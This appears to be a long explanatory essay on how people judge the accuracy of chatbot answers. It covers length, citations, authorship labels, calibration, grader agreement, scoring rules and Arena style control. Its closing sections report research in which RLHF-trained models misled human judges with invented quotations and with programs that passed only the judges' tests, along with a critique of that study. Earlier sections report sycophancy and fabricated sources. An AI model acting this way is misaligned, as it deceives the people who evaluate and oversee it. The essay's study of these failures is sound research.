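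The suspicious participants weren't necessarily better judges. Someone who distrusts every assertive answer has only reversed the bias, since she will reject the correct ones too. It is more useful to ask whether the chatbot can support its claim, because true claims are usually easier to support than false ones. Tentative wording isn't always a useful warning either. If a chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to one answer in ten at random, the phrase makes it seem humble but doesn't help the user identify wrong answers.

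### Length, density and references

Finding ten relevant sources may take a person hours, while a chatbot can produce ten references in seconds, some of which may be irrelevant or invented.

*Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (AIhub, 2026) reports on a test in which five chatbots answered 250 health questions. None of them reliably produced fully accurate reference lists. They did best on vaccines and cancer, where there is a large and well-organized body of research, but about a quarter of those answers were still problematic. Of the answers to open-ended questions, 32% were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. Open-ended questions leave a chatbot more room to elaborate, so a judge who is reassured by a full, discursive answer may be reassured most where serious errors are most common.

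In *Plausibility as Failure*, three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots and took density and references as signs of quality. The first round of questions concerned real events, the second concerned everyday problems, and the third included things that didn't exist. One question in the third round was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" supposedly held in Brussels in April 2025. Google's Gemini said the summit had taken place, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources. The sources covered topics that such a summit might have discussed, but none mentioned the summit. A judge who checked only that the sources were respectable, without reading them, would have been reassured.

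Asked about the rights of delayed bus passengers, Gemini answered in 1,551 words, ChatGPT in 914, DeepSeek in 910 and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, in only 386. The researchers saw no matching difference in quality. Le Chat's short answer relied on the rules for flights and gave the wrong phone number for the bus company, so distrusting long answers would not have helped a judge either.

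The researchers report that as the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. The study had only three evaluators, all in the same academic field, so it is more useful for describing how people go wrong than for estimating how often they do. The researchers also changed the questions and the evaluation forms between rounds, so they can't attribute the evaluators' behaviour to density alone.

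A larger 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found a similar pattern in four AI search engines that attach citations to their answers. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems whose answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. With only four systems, this could be a coincidence, as with the four Llama models.

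Search Arena, a 2025 dataset of about 24,000 conversations with AI search systems, includes about 12,000 votes in which users chose between two answers. Users tended to prefer the answer with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. This is consistent with voters counting citations without opening them, since checking whether eight pages support eight sentences could take half an hour.

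These votes show that citation count matters to users, but not how it relates to accuracy. To find that out, researchers would have to check the facts in both answers as well as the links, because a true sentence can have an irrelevant citation and a false sentence can be supported by a page that is wrong.

### Who the reader thinks wrote it

Readers also respond to what they believe about a text's author. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to measure this effect and the effect of bad reasoning on the same scale. After a short introduction to logical fallacies, 505 people in the United States each rated the logical accuracy, from 1 to 5, of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people should stick with tradition because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal.

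The researchers told some participants that a human had written the comments, and others that the author was an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. The rest saw no label. Humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance. Sound comments averaged 3.84 overall and got similar ratings under every label, but the ratings of fallacious comments depended heavily on the label. The gaps in the table are differences from that 3.84 average.

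| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Gap below sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.47 |
| Human | 3.35 | 0.49 |

Participants rated fallacious comments about 1.3 points lower than sound ones when both carried the AI label. Changing the label to "human" raised the ratings of fallacious comments by about 0.8 points, more than 60% of that difference, but did not raise the ratings of sound comments. The gap in average ratings between good and bad arguments was about a third as large among participants who saw the human label as among those who saw no label.

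Nahar and colleagues report partial eta squared, the usual measure of effect size, which compares the variation due to an effect with that variation plus the unexplained remainder. The figure that matters for discrimination is the 0.44 for the interaction, meaning how far the effect of a fallacy depended on the label. The overall effect of labels was only 0.12, compared with 0.80 for fallacies, which could make labels seem less important than they were. The 0.12 is an average over sound and fallacious comments, and it is modest because labels hardly affected the sound ones.

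Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished faster, in about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others. Nahar and colleagues suggest that these labels led people to examine the comments less carefully. The result also held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled afterwards which label they had seen.

The AI label didn't make participants better judges than having no label did, but the human labels made them worse. Chatbot users may therefore not judge answers any better for knowing that an AI wrote them. The risk of being misled is greatest when someone passes on a chatbot's answer, as when a colleague pastes one into an email and mentions that she "used AI to tidy it up". Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a human's ideas polished by AI, and gave such comments nearly the same benefit of the doubt as comments with no AI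 involvement.

The result applies only to a limited extent to factual answers, because the comments were opinions and a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. Half the comments contained fallacies, which is probably a higher share than people meet in ordinary reading. Even experts often disagree about which comments in this collection are fallacious, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. The labels hardly affected three language models that rated the same comments, but each model's ratings showed a smaller gap between sound and fallacious comments than those of participants without labels. The widest gap among the models was 1.24 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

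Comparisons between style and accuracy also depend on which errors a researcher chooses. In 2024, Nahar and another group of colleagues showed 419 people texts that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. People rated the genuine texts as the most truthful and those with major hallucinations as the least. Suppose eloquence raises a text's rating by one point, a major error lowers it by two points and a minor error lowers it by half a point. Accuracy then matters twice as much as style in an experiment with major errors, but half as much in one with minor errors. A claim that style counts for as much as accuracy is therefore incomplete without the severity of the errors. They also found that a warning made people rate the hallucinations as less truthful without significantly changing their ratings of genuine texts, so warnings can help people tell the two apart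 in some settings, even though the icon in the Penn State experiment did not reduce trust.

### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena can't give its voters the same facts in two styles, because they ask their own questions and see whatever the systems write. Its operators instead estimate the effect of style from the votes. The ranking starts from a standard model of paired contests, in which each system has a strength $\beta$ and the probability that system A beats system B depends on the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in style. With length alone, the formula is

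$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the length of A's answer minus the length of the other answer, divided by their combined length and scaled so that one standard deviation equals 1. The values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are those that best fit all the votes together. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the effect of length, and it is positive if voters choose the longer answer more often than the strengths of the two systems would predict. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how the systems would compare if their answers had the same length. The full version also has terms for headings, lists and bold text.

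When the operators introduced this method in August 2024, they estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.25. Between two equally strong systems, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time instead of 50%. Once length was included, the coefficients for headings, lists and bold text were between 0.02 and 0.03, and 0.03 raises the chance of winning only to about 51%. A few percentage points can still matter when the leading systems are ranked close together. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

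The adjusted ranking doesn't measure accuracy, because the adjustment removes only the effects of features that the operators chose to count. If voters like a warm or confident tone, that preference still affects the strengths. The adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose a system often adds fifty words about an important exception, and voters reward it because the exception is correct and useful. The formula will attribute part of that reward to length, and the system will lose some of the advantage it earned.

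The Arena records no reference answers, so its data can't show how much length matters compared with accuracy. If somebody checked the answers, the formula could include a term for it:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z + \delta c)}}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if only A's answer is right, −1 if only B's is right, and 0 otherwise. The ratio of $\gamma$ to $\delta$ would measure the effect of length relative to that of accuracy. For example, if $\gamma$ were 0.25, $\delta$ were 1, and the systems were equally strong, a right answer would beat a wrong one of the same length about 73% of the time. If the wrong answer were one standard deviation longer, the right one would win about 68% of the time.

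Adding accuracy would also change the estimate for length. If longer answers are right more often, leaving out $c$ makes some of the effect of being right look like an effect of length, so voters seem more biased toward long answers than they are. They seem less biased than they are if longer answers are wrong more often.

### When length and citations deserve some weight

It can be reasonable to prefer a longer answer with more citations. A judge can check more steps in a mathematical answer that includes the working, and she can look up the statute that a legal answer cites. Longer answers could also be better for reasons she can't see, perhaps because the model writes more when it has more relevant material. By the same condition that Reber and Unkelbach apply to fluency, citations are evidence of accuracy if right answers have them more often than wrong ones do.

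Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones have citations. An answer with citations then has a 68% chance of being right, and one without has a 47% chance. A judge who ignored citations would lose useful information, but one who was 90% sure of every answer with citations would be giving a weak cue far too much weight. Most experiments on style remove the connection between the cue and accuracy, as the experiments on repetition did, so they can't show whether judges give the cue the right weight.

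The audit of search engines found that about three-quarters of citations supported their sentences in 2023, so citations could help a judge assess answers from a single system. But the systems that seemed more useful had worse citations, so relying on citations could mislead a judge who was comparing two systems.

Whether length deserves weight also depends on why an answer is long. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that political chatbots that packed their arguments with factual claims also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot that has to supply a very large number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and use worse ones. Under such an instruction, a denser answer is more likely to contain falsehoods. This explanation doesn't apply to an answer that is equally long because the question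 has several parts.

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports a comparison of five models with versions trained to be warm and empathetic, using more than 400,000 responses. The warm versions made between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes on important topics, such as medical advice and conspiracy claims. They were also about 40 per cent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, a form of sycophancy. When a user wrote that he thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that this was false, while its warm version suggested exploring the idea and mentioned declassified documents.

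As a made-up example, suppose an original model is right 80% of the time and its warm version 70%. A judge who doesn't know which one wrote an answer should be a little less confident if the answer is warm. People who respond to warmth as Liao and Sundar's participants responded to conversational wording would become more confident instead. Versions that the researchers trained to be colder were only as accurate as the originals, so coldness isn't a sign of accuracy either.

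To decide how much weight a cue deserves, a judge would need to know how often this model's right answers to questions like hers are long, warm or well referenced, and how often its wrong ones are. She rarely has those figures. Steyvers and colleagues had them for the length of explanations, and found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike the other cues, citations are something the judge can open, and once she has read the cited page, she can go by what it says instead of the number of links.

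## How well judges' confidence matches their correctness

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the option it picks as its confidence. Readers see only the explanation the model writes afterward. A model could assign its answer a 46% probability and still write a firm, orderly explanation of why it must be right.

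Steyvers and colleagues measured how much readers lose by this. They tested three models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered the 336 trivia questions. For trivia, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Of the 301 US-based participants, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations and 179 read reworded ones. Each participant judged 40 answers.

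The table compares the models' confidence with the participants'. A lower calibration error is better, and so is a higher AUC.

| Model | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording | AUC: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
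| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, participants gave the right answer more confidence than the wrong one in about 59 or 60 of every 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50. The models' own confidence ranked 75 to 78 pairs correctly. This gap in discrimination was large for all three models, but the gap in calibration was not. On trivia, people's calibration error was only slightly higher than GPT-4o mini's, partly because that model was underconfident, so calibration alone makes the trivia judges look almost as good as the model.

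Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment, so a reader who had learned to expect 85% would look overconfident. But PaLM 2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the whole collection (51%), so the choice of questions can't explain the overconfidence of its readers, who had the largest calibration error of all.

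In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so overruling it slightly lowered their accuracy.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The 179 people who read altered explanations saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Others had about 24 to 34 words, and the shortest had about nine, giving only the opening phrase and the answer. Readers' confidence rose with more assured wording and with length. But the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones.

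Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence, using only those existing ratings where the two already matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" wording when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and ratings of "sure" wording when it was above 75%. Matching closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o mini and a third for PaLM 2.

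These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

However, matched wording didn't make people's own multiple-choice answers more accurate. They could now tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the correct answers.

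The improvement also comes entirely from the model's confidence, so it is limited by how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy, and readers would be worse off if a model expressed certainty based on a bad estimate. The match varies a good deal among current models. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that models are overconfident on average, as people are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is generally higher when they are right, but on one benchmark all eight models were overconfident, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models' confidence is largely unrelated to whether they are right. The last two papers asked models to report their confidence, which may be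 less informative than the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used.

### Tests with newer models

The closest newer test used DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges to high-school graduates, chosen because they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

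People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 75% and 58%, and those who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% and 55%. The gap between right and wrong answers therefore grew from about 8 points to 17 with the explanation and 21 with the reasoning, which doesn't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that explanations and reasoning persuade people without informing them. But each group had only 25 people, so any of these gaps could easily be off by ten points, and the safer conclusion is that every group was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUCs for all the groups lie between 0.54 and 0.60, much like those for the older models.

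In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Their confidence was about 0.14 points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong. It was about 0.25 points higher when the AI was very certain than when it wasn't, so the AI's certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did.

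*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, found that people were more accurate when they were more confident. The relation was stronger for decisions about census records than for decisions about students, so how well confidence indicates accuracy seems to depend on the task. The type of explanation made no clear difference to the relation.

### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

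Judges can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI tool declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

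Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up correct answers for wrong ones.

In one of the experiments, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The group without AI had an average confidence of about 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. The group with AI had an average confidence of 76 but got only 10% right. The average without AI includes people who had just said they didn't know, but even if all of them had put their confidence at zero, the average for the other answers would have been only about 36.

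These questions ask about details that rarely appear in text online. The researchers picked them because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. The experiments therefore show how wrong advice affects people, but not how often an AI's advice is wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got these questions right, although all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one.

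Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined. Answering therefore gained them money on average only if their answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, the payments had no significant effect on how often people declined. In the next, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question. People with AI then asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same rule. If these figures are shares of all the questions, people with AI lost about 6 cents a question and people without it lost about half a cent.

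The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries. The share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1% without payments, and from 39% to 7% with them.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and those that had always been wrong 21%. When participants didn't see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers don't count as a real difference. People learned nothing useful about the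 assistant's record from five minutes of conversation on each question alone. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that people need feedback before their intuitions deserve trust.

### Confidence follows the popular answer

People's confidence can mislead them even when no AI is involved. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident in an answer when more other people would choose it too. Most people get most general-knowledge questions right, so confident answers are usually correct. But on questions that most people get wrong, those who choose the wrong answer are more confident than those who choose the right one.

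Koriat's explanation is that people facing the same question draw on mostly the same clues. Each person thinks of a few, and is more confident the more those clues agree. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the clues that come to mind favour Sydney. Each person thinks of five clues at random and goes with the majority. All five will favour Sydney for about 17% of people ($0.7^5$), and all five will favour Canberra, the correct answer, for only 0.2% ($0.3^5$). The most confident people are those whose clues all agree, and fewer than 2% of them are right, compared with 30% of the least confident, whose clues split three to two. If 70% of the clues favoured Canberra instead, over 98% of the most confident people would be right.

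Jones and colleagues' questions were hard in this way. Each had two possible answers, and the 90 students who tried them out were right 47% of the time, though their average confidence was 64%. Only 19% correctly answered a question about a canoe. On a question like that, Koriat's finding predicts that the most confident students would be the most likely to be wrong.

Judges' confidence in a chatbot's wrong answer depends partly on whether people make the same mistake. If the model has picked up a common misconception from human writing, most judges will have the same wrong answer in mind and accept it with high confidence. If it has instead invented a birth year for a composer, a judge will remember nothing that supports that year and may well be less sure of it. So even a judge whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well overall could do worse than chance on common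 misconceptions.

Marcoccia and colleagues point to a result that fits Koriat's account less well. On that account, a clue against a person's own answer should lower her confidence, but advice that was nearly always wrong raised it. One possible reason is that few participants had a belief about the turtle that the advice could contradict.

### Guessing from one answer what else a model can do

Confidence in an answer also depends on the answers that came before it. A user who has seen a chatbot solve a physics problem will probably trust it with an easier one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, before and after showing them its answer to another question. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

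People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. The changes they did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict which pairs would produce them, with an AUC of 0.81. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones.

These inferences work for people because human abilities tend to go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of expecting a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. Models' abilities are less closely linked. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, and then failed at basic arithmetic. Magnus had the same worry about testing a chatbot on familiar topics and trusting it on others.

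A more capable model can therefore be worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced calculus problem will reasonably trust it with an elementary one that she would never have given the first model, and it will fail.

To test this with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations fitted eight of them. For each question, the score is

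$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the probability a person assigns to the model being right. $\alpha$ sets how much more it matters to distrust the model when it is wrong than to trust it when it is right. With $\alpha = 1$, the person should use the model whenever $b$ is above 50%. With $\alpha = 99$, which might suit medical advice, they should use it only when $b$ is above 99%.

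GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when the stakes were low (0.569) and the worst when they were high (0.379). Vafa and colleagues infer that larger models can give people false confidence. But the scores barely differ at high stakes, where the best model, the small and much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. With $\alpha$ so large, the score depends almost entirely on how much people distrust the model on questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca 61%. These expectations also came from BERT, since the researchers didn't survey people about each model. The roughly 60% chance of success that people gave the models on questions they failed seems more important than the order of the models, all of which are now old.

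Explanations may not help people predict a model's answers either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people guessed how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

AI companies can't ask every grader how she arrived at a rating, so they often check whether graders agree. Low agreement may only mean that graders use the scale differently. In *Beyond Belief*, a study of misinformation by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), two people rated the same 180 short texts written by language models on how trustworthy each would feel to an average reader, from 1 to 5. One rater's average was 3.53 and the other's was 2.75, and they gave the same rating only 46% of the time. If a company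 kept only texts rated 4 or higher, whether it kept a text could depend on who rated it.

When two people instead chose the more trustworthy of two texts, they agreed on 87% of 200 pairs. Some of the improvement comes from having only three options (either text or a tie) instead of five. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.35 to 0.79. Choosing between two texts avoids the problem of one grader's 4 being another's 3. Subtracting each grader's average from her ratings, another common remedy, would have helped only partly here because the two graders didn't differ by the same amount across the scale.

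The 87% shows that two people had similar ideas of what sounds trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that either could detect falsehoods. There were also few falsehoods to detect. When the researchers checked 150 of the generated texts that had passed their automatic filter, they found 114 true, 28 impossible to verify, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

Suppose two graders mark answers as right or wrong and agree on a share $A$ of them. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is correct. Where they agree, they are both correct or both mistaken. If $q$ is the share of their agreed verdicts that are correct, then

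$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1-A}{2} + A\,q$$

If the graders agree 87% of the time, their average accuracy could be anything from 6.5% to 93.5%, depending on $q$. Low agreement limits how accurate they can be on average (at most 75% if they agree half the time), but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, since they could agree on every answer and always be wrong.

As with Lewis's witnesses, independence matters. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, so paying for two extra graders adds no accuracy.

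Steyvers and colleagues' participants shared a source of error. They agreed moderately well about which combinations of wording and length deserved confidence, but the researchers had assigned these combinations without regard to whether an answer was right, so this agreement couldn't help anyone find the right answers. The researchers averaged each person's confidence for each combination, and the correlation between one person's averages and another's was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia.

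### Paying graders for honest confidence

Suppose the company asks Priya, its paid grader, for the probability that an answer is right, and pays her more when her figure is closer to the truth. Some payment formulas would reward her for exaggerating. One example is deducting the distance between her figure and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If she is 70% sure and says so, her expected deduction is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 0.42, but if she claims to be certain, it is only 0.30.

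Squaring the distance fixes this. If $p$ is her real confidence and $c$ is what she reports, her expected deduction is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $c = p$, so she minimizes her expected deduction by reporting honestly. If she is 70% confident, her expected deduction is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. This rule is the Brier score, the best known of the proper scoring rules. Researchers also use it to grade models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, where lower is better.

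A scoring rule gives Priya a reason to report her confidence honestly, but it doesn't help her judge which answers are right. If 60% of the answers are right and she can't tell which, she does best by saying 60% every time, for an average deduction of 0.24. If she could sort the same answers into two equal piles, one 90% right and the other 30% right, and reported those percentages, the average would fall to 0.15. The rule therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, and a company could use it to find out which graders can tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues paid participants for each correct judgement, but they were still right only 54% to 60% of the time.

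The company also needs a reference answer for every judgement it scores. It could mix in some answers that it has already checked, without telling Priya which ones. Using the majority verdict of the other graders would be cheaper, but Priya would then earn the most by reporting the chance that they will agree with her. If a chatbot correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but 80% of the other graders think it is Sydney, Priya would earn the most by reporting 20%, even if she knows the chatbot is right.

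## Whether training on human approval weakens the link

A company may use ratings from Priya, its paid grader, to train its next model. If she tends to rate answers with statistics more highly, the model will learn to include statistics, whether or not they are real. Statistics might once have been a fair sign of a well-researched answer, but they stop being one when the model puts them in every answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize for it.

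### A rating made of soundness and style

Suppose a judge's rating is the sum of an answer's soundness, $S$, and its style, $T$. Soundness is how correct and well supported the answer is, and style is everything else that affects the rating. Measure both from their averages, and assume that they are normally distributed and independent of each other. If an answer's rating is $r$ above average, its expected soundness is

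$$E[S \mid S + T = r] = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_T^2}\; r$$

Here $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of soundness and style, which measure how widely answers vary in each. If both are 1, the fraction is a half, and an answer rated 2 above average has an expected soundness 1 above average. If training doubles the standard deviation of style, the fraction falls to a fifth, and an answer with the same rating has an expected soundness only 0.4 above average.

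Training might make style vary more between answers if the model learns persuasive tricks that work on only some questions. It might instead raise every answer's rating by the same amount, as consistent eloquence would, so that judges rank answers as well as before but accept more wrong ones. Suppose wrong answers' ratings average one standard deviation below a judge's threshold for acceptance, and right answers' ratings average one above it. She accepts 16% of the wrong answers and 84% of the right ones. If every rating rises by half a standard deviation, she accepts 31% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones.

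Training on approval can still make answers more sound. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest rating. If style and soundness vary equally, that answer will on average be about 2.5 above the mean in rating and 1.25 above the mean in soundness. If style varies twice as much as soundness, the gain in soundness is still about 0.8. The developer will overestimate the improvement if she judges it by the ratings.

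Soundness stops improving only if it conflicts with style, for example because the model makes its answers more impressive by adding details it has invented. If $\rho$ is the correlation between soundness and style, the expected soundness becomes

$$E[S \mid S + T = r] = \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_T}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_S\sigma_T}\; r$$

When style has twice the spread of soundness and the two have a correlation of −0.5, answers with high ratings are no sounder than average. With a stronger negative correlation, they are less sound than average.

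Training on approval should therefore work well when judges can recognize sound answers and the model can produce them, but badly when judges can't recognize them or when the model can't find the right answer but can still write a convincing one. Real ratings are also more complicated than a sum of two independent parts, so only experiments can show which case is more common.

### Approval without accuracy

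In the best-known experiment, Wen and colleagues compared two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose one of two options and wrote an argument for it. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for coding, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They meant this to imitate their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

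They then asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers within three minutes, with the story available. They also asked 10 students with programming experience to judge programs within ten minutes, and the students could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
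|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only from questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't have come from the trained model getting different questions wrong.

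The judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Leniency alone would have led them to accept more answers of both kinds. About half of the reading answers were right, so the gap between how often judges accepted right and wrong answers is 100 points minus twice their error rate. By this rough calculation, the gap fell from 18 points to 4 with the Arena reward model and from 14 points to −17 with the other, where judges ended up accepting wrong answers more often than right ones.

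The judges' comments suggest why. The untrained reading model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, while the trained model stuck to its choice and supported it with invented quotations and figures that looked relevant. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. They put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on them compared with 540 on the untrained model's.

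### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that major bugs may account for much of its results. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no information about whether it was correct.

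The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it classified about 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. A model that can't find the answer can earn a higher reward only by arguing better for a guess. When they repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

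They then gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Training on approval now improved the answers, raising accuracy from 49% to 72%.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the stories. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing stories therefore can't fully explain that pattern, although the critics say at one point that they do. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, but the critics didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

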